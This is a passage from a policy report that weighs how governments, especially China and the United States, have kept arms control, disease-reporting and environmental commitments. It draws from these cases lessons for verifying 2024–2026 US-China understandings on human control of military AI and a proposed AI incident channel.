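### The alleged Chinese nuclear test of 2020

The most serious current accusation against China concerns nuclear testing. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons of TNT. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

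The test ban treaty is not in force, which complicates the legal position. It needs ratification by 44 named countries, but eight of them have never ratified it and Russia has revoked its ratification, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). China and the United States have only signed it, so they have a signatory's limited duty not to defeat its purpose. Both have also said that they observe a moratorium, which is a political commitment. The treaty's negotiators agreed that the ban covers any explosion that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, however small, according to the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German arms control experts.

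The evidence for the alleged test is a very weak seismic signal. Another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 near China's Lop Nur test site. He called it a "probable explosion" and said it was not typical of mining, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests.

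The CTBTO, which runs the treaty's global monitoring network, first said that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day. In a later statement (CTBTO, 2026), it said the network had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at the time the Americans named. The coordinates it gave are about 60 kilometres apart, though signals this weak are hard to locate. Both events were far below the roughly 500 tonnes at which the network can identify a nuclear test, so the CTBTO could not tell what had caused them.

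NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors possible nuclear tests, detected signals from the area that were consistent with an explosion. But its evidence came from a single station, and its head of seismology, Ben Dando, said the event might still have been natural (Connecticut Public, 2026). Satellite images were also inconclusive, according to CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*.

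Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the monitoring data again with a more sensitive method, which looks for signals resembling those of known events nearby. The search found 30 possible events over three days in a wide area around the site, 12 of them on the disputed date. Most occurred at hours that suggested mining or other industry. The signal Washington identified also fell within those hours, so its timing does not help distinguish a test from a mining blast. No analyst had reviewed the software's results.

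DiNanno said that China had hidden its tests by decoupling, setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic waves. Liang cites a 2012 American scientific review that found decoupling in rock could reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. A 300-ton explosion would look like one of about 8 to 15 tons, well below the network's general threshold. But the same review found that a country could not easily predict how much its cavity would muffle the explosion, so a secret test would risk exposure. A test below 100 tons could still help China check a weapon's safety or develop some simple designs.

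The treaty lets inspectors visit a suspicious site, but only after it enters into force. Yeaw also said that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its own test site in Nevada. If he is right, China has made the accusation harder to prove or disprove. The United States and China could help by ratifying the treaty, but it cannot enter into force until countries such as North Korea, India and Pakistan also join.

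The accusation came at a convenient time for the American government. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis". Yeaw later said that suspected Chinese tests justified preparing to resume testing, according to Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization*. The accusation may still be true, but independent evidence would be more persuasive than another American statement.

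### Reading the American compliance reports

Many of the accusations against Russia and China come from the U.S. Department of State's annual compliance report. The April 2025 edition, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements*, covers compliance by the United States and other countries. The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* points out that this edition repeated an earlier charge that Russia had conducted supercritical nuclear tests but did not mention any such testing by China. Yet the alleged Chinese test had taken place almost five years earlier. Officials may have kept the intelligence classified, or reached their conclusion only after the report appeared.

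The State Department relies on evidence from American intelligence agencies for its compliance reports, and internal Pentagon groups oversee the Pentagon's own compliance (U.S. Department of State, 2024). The reports routinely clear the United States. The department has access to information that outsiders lack, but readers usually see its conclusions without the evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised an earlier edition on these grounds.

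American accusations have a mixed record. Washington was right about Krasnoyarsk and the Soviet biological weapons programme, wrong about the *Yinhe* and probably right about the 9M729. Outsiders could eventually judge these cases because a government confessed, inspectors searched a ship or the missile was fired. The charge about Lop Nur hasn't been tested in any comparable way, so any assessment of China's compliance should treat it as unproven.

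### Legal culture, inspection and stakes

Russia admitted American inspectors under New START for years while, by the American account, it was violating the INF Treaty by developing the 9M729 missile. Differences in legal culture cannot explain this, because the same government made both decisions. New START had inspections throughout those years, while those under the INF Treaty had ended in 2001. This fits the rationalist argument that the risk of detection affects compliance.

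But Russia also had different interests in the two treaties. New START limited the American strategic forces that Russia feared most. The INF Treaty barred Russia from having missiles that China and several other neighbours were free to build, and Putin had complained about this since 2007. Russia might therefore have broken the INF Treaty even if inspections had continued. The old inspections might not have detected the violation, because they mainly covered declared sites, and the important evidence about the 9M729 came from its flight tests.

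Whether a state keeps admitting inspectors also depends on the stakes. New START's inspections survived Russia's annexation of Crimea but not the full-scale war in Ukraine. A government that wants to stop complying can shut inspectors out if it is willing to accept the suspicion this causes. North Korea did much the same. In 1992, IAEA samples from the Yongbyon nuclear complex indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. It refused access to two waste sites and in March 1993 announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors had detected a likely breach in one of the world's most closed countries, but this did not bring North Korea back into compliance.

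Legal culture may matter more for how long a secret lasts. The Soviet Union admitted the truth about its Krasnoyarsk radar, East Germany disclosed its missiles, and Yeltsin acknowledged the biological weapons programme, all when the political system was opening up or had just collapsed. In a stable one-party state, a treaty partner could wait decades for such a disclosure. It would have to rely more on its own satellites, sensors and spies, which can detect a large radar more easily than they can detect software.

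These cases are too few and too similar to measure the separate effects of law, inspection and stakes. Most involve the same two rivals, and governments tend to accept inspections when they already expect to comply. Nobody can count undetected breaches. China's record is especially limited because it has never admitted foreign inspectors to the military programmes it values most. It has accepted visits to chemical plants and civil reactors, which is evidence that it can manage routine inspections, but these visits do not show how it would treat inspectors at a data centre training a model it considered vital to its security.

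## How promises about use have been kept

Many promises about how a state will use a technology come with no inspectors. Compliance then depends on the government's own reasons for keeping its word and on the chance that a defector, a leaked memo or a victim's investigators will reveal a breach. Both American-Chinese understandings on military AI are promises of this kind. They are too recent to have much of a compliance record, but several older promises have long ones.

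### A weapons ban that nobody inspected

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its members promise "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" germs or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. A member that suspects another of a breach can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto an investigation of itself.

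The Soviet Union ratified the convention while expanding its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that officially made vaccines and other medical products. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States, estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its height.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the US government asked about the outbreak, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found that plausible. One of them, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, could not take a team to the city until 1992. The team found that most victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the plant on a single day. The cause had stayed in question for over a decade, even though the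 accident had killed people in a city of more than a million.

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, gave better evidence when he defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. The British and American governments pressed Gorbachev about it privately. Yeltsin publicly admitted it about 17 years after the convention took effect.

Some Soviet participants later said they had assumed that the United States was cheating too. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the American military destroyed its stocks. But Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, wrote in 2000 that American intelligence had fed Moscow false reports of a continuing secret programme. The CIA also defied a presidential order by keeping about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, a tiny amount compared with the Soviet stocks. The public learned of this only when the Senate investigated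 the agency in 1975.

Governments negotiated an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspectors would probably miss a determined cheater and might expose trade secrets and biodefence work. The State Department has said since 2021 that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme, which Russia denies. In 2022 Russia asked the Security Council to investigate its claim that the United States was supporting biological weapons work in Ukraine, and only China voted with it. The convention offers no reliable way to settle either accusation.

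### The pledge against commercial hacking

At their September 2015 summit, Presidents Obama and Xi made a political commitment that outsiders could partly check. Both governments promised not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" intended to give companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage. The United States had charged five Chinese army officers with commercial hacking in 2014 and threatened sanctions in the weeks before the summit.

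Security companies that investigate break-ins for their clients could observe some of what followed. One of them, FireEye, reported in June 2016 that break-ins by 72 suspected Chinese groups had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years. This is good evidence that Chinese conduct changed, but poor evidence that the pledge was the cause, because the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. The indictments, public exposure of Chinese hackers and Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces could all have contributed, and some groups may have become harder to detect. Another company, CrowdStrike, said that hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the pledge.

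In November 2018, during the trade war that began that year, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China was violating the pledge. A month later American prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers over a long campaign against companies, alleging that they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. China replied that it had never taken part in or supported the theft of commercial secrets. It also complained of American spying, which according to Snowden's documents had reached the Chinese company Huawei. The United States defended its spying by saying that it does not pass stolen secrets to American firms.

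Both that defence and the pledge itself depend on the purpose of the spying. If Chinese hackers steal the design of a jet engine, their government can call it military espionage even if a state-owned manufacturer later uses the design in an airliner. Investigators can often trace an intrusion but can seldom show why someone ordered it. A promise to use military AI only for defence would have the same weakness.

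### Open breaches in Hong Kong and the South China Sea

Britain and China ratified the Sino-British Joint Declaration of 1984 and registered it with the United Nations as a treaty. In it, China declared that Hong Kong would have "executive, legislative and independent judicial power, including that of final adjudication". China promised to maintain these powers for 50 years, along with the city's economic system and freedoms, including speech and assembly. No court has jurisdiction over disputes about the treaty, and the joint body in which the two governments discussed it closed at the start of 2000.

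Hong Kong has kept its own currency, low taxes and commercial law, but less of its political autonomy. In June 2020 the Standing Committee in Beijing imposed a national security law without a vote in Hong Kong's legislature. The law lets the city's leader choose which judges may hear security cases and mainland authorities take over some of those cases. In 2021 Beijing cut the number of directly elected seats in the legislature from 35 of 70 to 20 of 90 and had a committee vet every candidate. Britain then declared that China was in continuing non-compliance with the treaty. The treaty promised an elected legislature but didn't fix how many seats voters would fill directly, so whether the electoral changes breached it is more debatable than whether the restrictions on speech did.

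Beijing argues that the promises only stated Chinese policy, and that Britain has had no right to supervise Hong Kong since 1997. The first claim is hard to reconcile with Article 7 of the treaty, in which both governments agree to implement the declarations. Beijing also says that national security was always the central government's responsibility and that it had to restore order after the protests of 2019, some of which were violent. It accuses Britain of breaking its own word over a special passport for Hong Kong residents. Britain said in 1984 that the passport would carry no right to live in Britain, but later offered its holders a route to citizenship.

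Hong Kong's economy was about 18 per cent the size of mainland China's in 1997, but under 3 per cent by 2020. China has mostly kept the promises that still bring it money, which fits the rationalist account. The city's independent courts and lively press could not stop the security law, because the Standing Committee has the final power to interpret Hong Kong's constitution.

When China ratified the UN law of the sea convention in 1996, it promised to comply with arbitral awards, which under the convention are "final and without appeal". Members may exclude some subjects from arbitration, and in 2006 China excluded disputes over sea boundaries, historic titles and military activities. When the Philippines brought a case over the South China Sea in 2013, China refused to take part, arguing that the dispute was really about boundaries and the ownership of islands.

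The tribunal decided it could hear most of the claims. In July 2016 it found that China had no legal basis for historic rights to resources inside the "nine-dash line" on its maps, and that Chinese ships had unlawfully kept Filipino fishermen away from Scarborough Shoal. It did not rule on who owned the islands. China called the award null and void.

Chinese conduct has sometimes matched parts of the award anyway. Filipino fishermen returned to the shoal in late 2016 after a new Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, improved relations with China. In 2019 the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a research project in Washington, judged that China was complying with two of eleven parts of the ruling. Since 2023 the Chinese coast guard has repeatedly fired water cannon at Philippine vessels, often with journalists on board to film it. The publicity has won the Philippines foreign support,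 but China has not given up its claim. Better detection would do little to restrain a government willing to be seen breaking an AI agreement.

### American interrogation after 2001

The United States broke the ban on torture, one of the clearest in international law, even though it has independent courts and newspapers that print secrets. The Convention against Torture, which it ratified in 1994, forbids officials from intentionally inflicting severe pain or suffering for purposes such as obtaining information. Under Article 2, "no exceptional circumstances whatsoever" can justify torture. A federal statute also makes torture abroad a crime.

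After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA held terrorism suspects in secret prisons abroad. In August 2002, Justice Department lawyers advised that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death. They also approved ten techniques, including waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a cloth on a prisoner's face so that he feels he is drowning. The CIA waterboarded one prisoner at least 83 times that month and a second prisoner 183 times in March 2003. The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2014 report counted at least 119 prisoners in the programme, of whom at least 39 underwent the harsher techniques.

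The Bush administration maintained that the United States did not torture, but it would hardly have accepted the same reading of the treaty from another government. After the Second World War, American military tribunals had punished Japanese soldiers for abuses that included forcing water into prisoners, and the State Department had criticised near-drowning in its reports on other countries. President Obama said in 2014 that "we tortured some folks". Former CIA leaders still defend the programme as lawful and say it saved lives, a claim the Senate report disputes.

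CIA officers had asked for written legal approval because they feared prosecution, so the statute did worry them. Government lawyers could relieve that worry in secret, without any judge seeing their opinions. Other restraints came later:

| Date | Event | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| January 2003 | The CIA's inspector general began a review | The last known waterboarding took place in March |
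| April to June 2004 | The press published photographs of abuse at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, then the main legal opinion | The Justice Department withdrew the opinion, but secretly approved the techniques again in 2005 |
| November to December 2005 | The Washington Post revealed the secret prisons, and Congress banned cruel treatment | President Bush signed the law but reserved the right to interpret it |
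| June 2006 | The Supreme Court held that part of the Geneva Conventions protected al-Qaeda prisoners | The CIA moved 14 prisoners to Guantánamo Bay and resumed with fewer techniques in 2007 |
| January 2009 | President Obama limited interrogators to the army's manual | The programme ended, after the last harsh interrogation in November 2007 |

Courts, leaks and the press exposed the breach and then helped to narrow it over several years, but they did not prevent it. No official who approved the programme faced criminal charges, and courts dismissed several prisoners' lawsuits after the government argued that hearing them would reveal state secrets. In 2005 the CIA destroyed 92 videotapes of interrogations.

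Exposure still came much sooner in the United States than in the Soviet Union. The Soviet programme stayed officially secret for 17 years after the convention took effect, even though it employed far more people who might have talked. American newspapers reported the CIA's waterboarding in May 2004, about 21 months after it began, but the CIA had already stopped by then. If a forbidden military use of AI gave an advantage within a year or two, a free press might report it too late to matter.

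### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that Biden and Xi, meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirmed "the need to maintain human control" over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is a political commitment. Biden's national security adviser said it was the first such statement by the two countries, according to the White House's *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

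Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary also echoed the American sentence, although the foreign ministry did not immediately comment. Because both governments published the promise, neither can easily deny having made it. The Lowy Institute compared the two accounts and singled out the nuclear sentence as the notable development in an American text that otherwise largely repeated the previous year's.

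The promise affirms "the need" for human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) described it more firmly, as an agreement that humans would make any decision to deploy them. Software could still interpret the radar signals, estimate how many minutes remain and recommend a response, leaving a president to approve a conclusion he has no time to check.

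The United States gave up almost nothing by agreeing, because its 2022 nuclear posture review had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. China had its own reasons for caution. Lonergan cites a 2021 Chinese position paper which warned that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. GZERO Media says China agreed after months of reported resistance, which may reflect Beijing's reluctance to discuss its nuclear forces at all more than any wish to automate them. Both governments are probably complying, but they would probably have acted the same way without the statement.

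### The 2026 understanding on military decisions

The second understanding is much less clear. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the result on CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that the leaders "agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". The administration calls AI "SI", short for "super intelligence". In the same sentence, Bessent said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and he later spoke only of launching a "major military operation".

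These versions would require different things. Some American warships and Patriot air defence batteries have automatic modes that can fire at incoming missiles without separate approval for each shot. Those modes may break a promise to involve humans in every military decision, unless the officer who switched the system on counts as involved. They clearly do not break a promise that covers only major operations. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard that such systems can meet.

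The Chinese account does not include any version of Bessent's promise. Global Times (2026), relaying the state news agency Xinhua, reported that Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The report presented this as Xi's view and did not mention military decisions.

| | American account | Chinese account |
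|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Both leaders affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | An official summary echoed the point |
| November 2026 | Both leaders agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", or in "major" ones | Xi said that AI should always remain under human control |

Other American statements do not fill the gap. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, reports that Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". The White House did not reply to Frudd's request for more detail before publication. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the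 agreement would work.

The two governments did agree on a text about another subject that day. After a meeting with Putin, the United States, China and Russia published similar versions of a declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Ozimek's *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (2026). The declaration's four points do not include AI. It also commits nobody to much. Putin said afterwards that no one would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

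Treasury Secretary Bessent may have reported the conversation accurately, but the only detailed version of the understanding is his answer in a television interview. If an American official accused China of breaking the understanding, Beijing could therefore reply that it never made the promise Bessent described. A later American administration could make a similar denial.

Both armed forces also have reasons to automate more. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its adversaries. Neither plan by itself breaks Bessent's promise. Liao worries that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with humans, commanders under wartime pressure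 will come to rely on AI recommendations. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills that aim to preserve human accountability and judgment in the American military. Congress has not passed them, and it is unclear whether a court could enforce such a law against a classified system.

### Evidence that outsiders could use

Published doctrine is the easiest evidence to obtain. A Chinese military regulation requiring a named commander to approve each strike would support Bessent's account, though a secret order could override the regulation. Procurement records are slightly more informative. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown University found 343 AI contracts among more than 66,000 Chinese military procurement records from 2020. Such contracts can show that a unit is buying software to support its decisions, but not whether an officer may reject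 the software's advice. Armed forces also do not publish their most sensitive purchases.

A Soviet system called Perimeter shows how long basic facts about nuclear command can stay hidden. It went into service in 1985 to ensure retaliation if an American strike killed the leadership. By most accounts it was partly automatic but left the final launch decision to a few officers in a bunker. The American researcher Bruce Blair described it publicly only in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Until then, outsiders could not have known whether Moscow was keeping a promise like the one made in 2024.

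Human involvement is also a matter of degree. Suppose an officer approves 200 machine-selected targets in an hour, or one every 18 seconds. The records would show a human decision every time. To judge whether the officer controlled anything, an outsider would need to know what information was on the screen, how often officers rejected a recommendation, and what happened to those who did. Governments are unlikely to give a rival such records from a live command system, but the two armed forces could describe their procedures to each other or demonstrate them in an exercise.

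Without such access, outsiders may have to draw conclusions from the absence of leaks, which is more informative about an open country than a closed one. In an invented example, an observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that each government is secretly breaking its promise. If a breach in the United States would have a 20 per cent chance of leaking each year, five years without a leak should lower the observer's suspicion to about 8 per cent. If the yearly chance in China is 2 per cent, the same five years should lower it only to about 18 per cent. The observer would therefore remain more suspicious of China even if it were complying just as fully.

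## How commitments to report have been kept

Reporting commitments are the most direct test of whether a government that controls information will share bad news while it is still useful. Most of the evidence comes from older agreements on disease, trade, plutonium and a banned gas. In several of these cases, outsiders eventually found out what had happened without relying on what the government reported.

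### Disease outbreaks

In November 2002, people in Guangdong province in southern China began to fall ill with a new pneumonia, later named SARS. Provincial health officials were investigating it by January, but China did not tell the World Health Organization (WHO) until 11 February 2003, when it reported 305 cases and five deaths. Chinese rules at the time treated epidemics as state secrets until the health ministry announced them. China did not break a specific reporting commitment by waiting, because the international health regulations then in force required reports only of cholera, plague and yellow fever.

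Official figures stayed far too low after that first report. On 3 April the health minister said that Beijing had 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, wrote to the media that one military hospital had about 60, and Time magazine published his account. On 20 April the government raised Beijing's total from 37 to 339 and dismissed both the minister and the city's mayor. Military hospitals had not been reporting to civilian health officials, so some of those who gave the false figures may not have known they were wrong.

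Governments rewrote the health regulations in 2005, partly because of SARS. A state must now notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may become an international emergency. To decide whether an event qualifies, officials answer four questions:

- Is its effect on public health serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
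- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

Under the International Health Regulations, a state must notify WHO of a health event if the answer to any two of the four assessment questions is yes. A few diseases, including SARS, are always notifiable. WHO may also ask a state to confirm information from journalists, doctors or other governments, and the state must give a first reply within 24 hours. The regulations contain no penalties.

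COVID-19 tested the new rules in China. On 30 December 2019 Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals an urgent notice about a pneumonia of unknown cause, and it leaked. The next day the commission published a bulletin about 27 cases. WHO learned of the outbreak from that bulletin and from an internet alert service, and asked China for confirmation on 1 January. China replied on 3 January, the same day that police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned colleagues in a private message.

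After SARS, China built an electronic system that let hospitals report unusual infections directly to the national disease control centre. In December 2019, doctors in Wuhan mostly reported to local health officials instead, and those officials were slow to pass the information on. The central government was responsible for later delays. According to an Associated Press investigation in June 2020, three government laboratories had decoded the virus's genome more than a week before it became public on 11 January. A Shanghai professor's team released the genome without official permission. Chinese officials did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people.

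The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO set up at its members' request, published its main report in May 2021. The panel credited clinicians in Wuhan with spotting the unusual cases quickly, but found the formal procedures for notification and emergency declarations much too slow. In an earlier report, it said that Chinese local and national authorities could have acted more forcefully in January 2020. It also criticised the many countries that waited through February to see what would happen, after WHO had declared an emergency on 30 January. Faster reporting by China would have helped only governments that were ready to use the information.

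The first official word reached WHO weeks after doctors noticed the illness, compared with months for SARS. Better rules, better laboratories and the internet could each explain part of the improvement. The panel wanted WHO to be able to publish outbreak information without the government's approval and to send experts at short notice, which would make early warning depend less on the state where the outbreak began.

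Open governments also have reasons to stay silent, because honest reporting can harm the country that does it. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant in November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had banned flights from southern Africa. The United States reported its first cases of a new swine flu in April 2009 within days of identifying them. But in January 2025 the Trump administration ordered the country's disease control agency to stop communicating with WHO, and a year later the United States left the organisation. Independent courts and newspapers did not prevent this, although they would still make it hard to hide an outbreak inside the country.

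### Subsidies and civil plutonium

World Trade Organization rules require members to regularly notify one another of their subsidies to particular industries. Notifying a subsidy is not an admission that it is illegal, but it shows competitors what they could complain about. China joined the organization in December 2001 and filed its first notification in 2006, covering only central government subsidies. It did not notify any provincial or local subsidies until 2016.

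Another member can fill such a gap with a "counter-notification". The United States filed one in 2011 covering about 200 Chinese programmes, which it compiled largely from Chinese laws and official announcements. The material was public, so secrecy cannot explain the omission. China may have lacked a complete list of what its provinces were paying, or may have preferred not to give other members one.

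Late reporting of subsidies is also common among democracies. In recent rounds, roughly half of all members have not filed on time. The United States went years without reporting its farm support, then filed figures for 2002 to 2005 together in October 2007, when other members were already challenging that support. Because so many members of every kind file late, this record provides little evidence about policy-first governments. It does show that governments neglect reporting when they face no penalty for filing late.

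China made a political commitment to report its civil plutonium. In 1997 nine countries, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed on guidelines under which each would publish its civil stock every year through the International Atomic Energy Agency. China declared 40.9 kilograms of separated civil plutonium as of the end of 2016, enough for about five bombs by the agency's usual measure of eight kilograms each. By 2025 it had published nothing for any later year.

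China stopped reporting when its figures were about to become more significant. It was building two fast reactors in Fujian province, which can produce plutonium well suited to weapons, and plants in Gansu province to separate plutonium from used fuel. China says the reactors and plants serve civil energy. The American government suspects that they could also supply a growing arsenal. China's silence does not show who is right, since a government might hide an embarrassing delay in a civil programme as readily as a diversion to weapons.

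Other states can see when a government stops filing an annual report, but not when it fails to mention an accident. An AI agreement could therefore require a statement every month, even when there is nothing to report. A government that wanted to hide an incident would then have to sign a false statement or miss a deadline its partner was watching.

### A banned gas in eastern China

The best evidence on how to tell a false report from an honest mistake comes from the case of CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol banned almost all production of it worldwide from 2010, and governments, including China's, reported that production had ended. Old foam leaks the gas for decades, so scientists expected its concentration in the air to keep falling at a fairly steady rate.

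In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in Nature that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by around 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent. Gas escaping from old foam was unlikely to explain the increase, so someone was probably making CFC-11 again. Their measurements, taken far from any factory, pointed to eastern Asia but were not enough to identify a country.

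The Environmental Investigation Agency, a London campaign group, reported in July 2018 that 18 Chinese companies in ten provinces had admitted using CFC-11 in foam. The chemical was cheaper than the legal substitutes. One source told the group that local officials called before inspections so that the factory could shut down in time.

Matthew Rigby and his colleagues traced the emissions more precisely in 2019, using stations on Jeju Island in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which record short peaks of pollution when the wind blows from the mainland. They ran weather models backwards from each peak to estimate where the gas had come from. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. The stations could not detect emissions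 from most of the rest of the world, including much of western China, so the source of the remaining increase was unknown.

The Chinese government questioned whether illegal producers could be responsible for so much gas, but its environment ministry inspected more than a thousand firms, closed illegal production sites and began building its own monitoring network. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang province sentenced the head of a foam company to ten months in prison for using CFC-11.

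The stations recorded the resulting fall in global emissions, which dropped by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019, to roughly 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the rise. Sunyoung Park and colleagues found in 2021 that emissions from eastern China had dropped by about 10,000 tonnes a year from their 2014–2017 level. That was around 60 per cent of the global fall, with a wide margin of error.

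China's illegal CFC production looks much more like a local breach than a secret national policy. The leadership had little to gain from cheaper foam, and China had accepted international money to close its CFC factories. Once the evidence was public, officials enforced the ban and emissions fell. If the leadership had organised the production, it would have had more reason to move or hide it. The evidence does not show that nobody in the central government knew, or that the government would have looked for the factories without foreign pressure. China was still out of compliance, because the treaty made the government responsible for what its companies produced.

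The case also had features that an AI agreement might lack. The gas drifts across borders, and its makers could not stop foreigners from sampling the air. The offenders were small businesses that the leadership could punish without giving up anything important. By contrast, the leadership's own plans might depend on a leading AI laboratory that exceeded a limit.

Air sampling has been less effective against a state-owned source. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a radioactive form of the metal ruthenium. Olivier Masson and colleagues, who collected more than 1,300 measurements, concluded in 2019 that it had probably come from the Mayak nuclear complex in Russia's southern Urals. Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation that owns the complex, denied that there had been an accident, and no government has accepted responsibility. The Soviet Union had joined a convention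 requiring early notice of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which became known abroad when a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Doses in Europe in 2017 were harmless, so it is debatable whether the convention required Russia to report. Measurement identified the probable source in both cases, but only China was willing to punish those responsible.

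### What the American-Chinese incident channel covers

The American-Chinese channel for AI incidents is so far only a proposal. On 20 September 2026, after talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security. He said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*).

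The two governments gave separate accounts of Xi's visit later that week, and their descriptions of the channel nearly match. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets out both. The White House wrote of "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and China's State Council used the same words with "AI" in place of "SI". Beijing therefore cannot easily deny agreeing to a channel. But neither sentence obliges anyone to use it, and neither repeats Bessent's proposed limit to national security.

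Bessent said a little more in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations on 10 November. The Treasury released his prepared text, which, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), described a direct channel through which either country could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models. The two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his warning that "our interests will not always coincide".

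The speech did not define "serious" or "promptly", so these words narrow the promise only slightly. Limiting the channel to a country's own models could also leave out important cases. If criminals in a third country used a Chinese model to attack an American hospital, Beijing might not consider itself responsible for reporting the incident.

A week later the channel was still on the agenda for Bessent's meeting with He in Shenzhen. Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reported that the talks had produced few tangible results, and that Chinese officials would not say whether they expected progress. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, published on the day Trump and Xi met, said the two sides were expected to settle the details within days. Trump told reporters that he and Xi favoured at least minimal safeguards on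 AI. When asked what those would be, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. In the interview that AsiaOne reported the next day, Bessent presented the understanding on military decisions as a major achievement of the trip. The report does not mention the channel.

### Choosing a threshold

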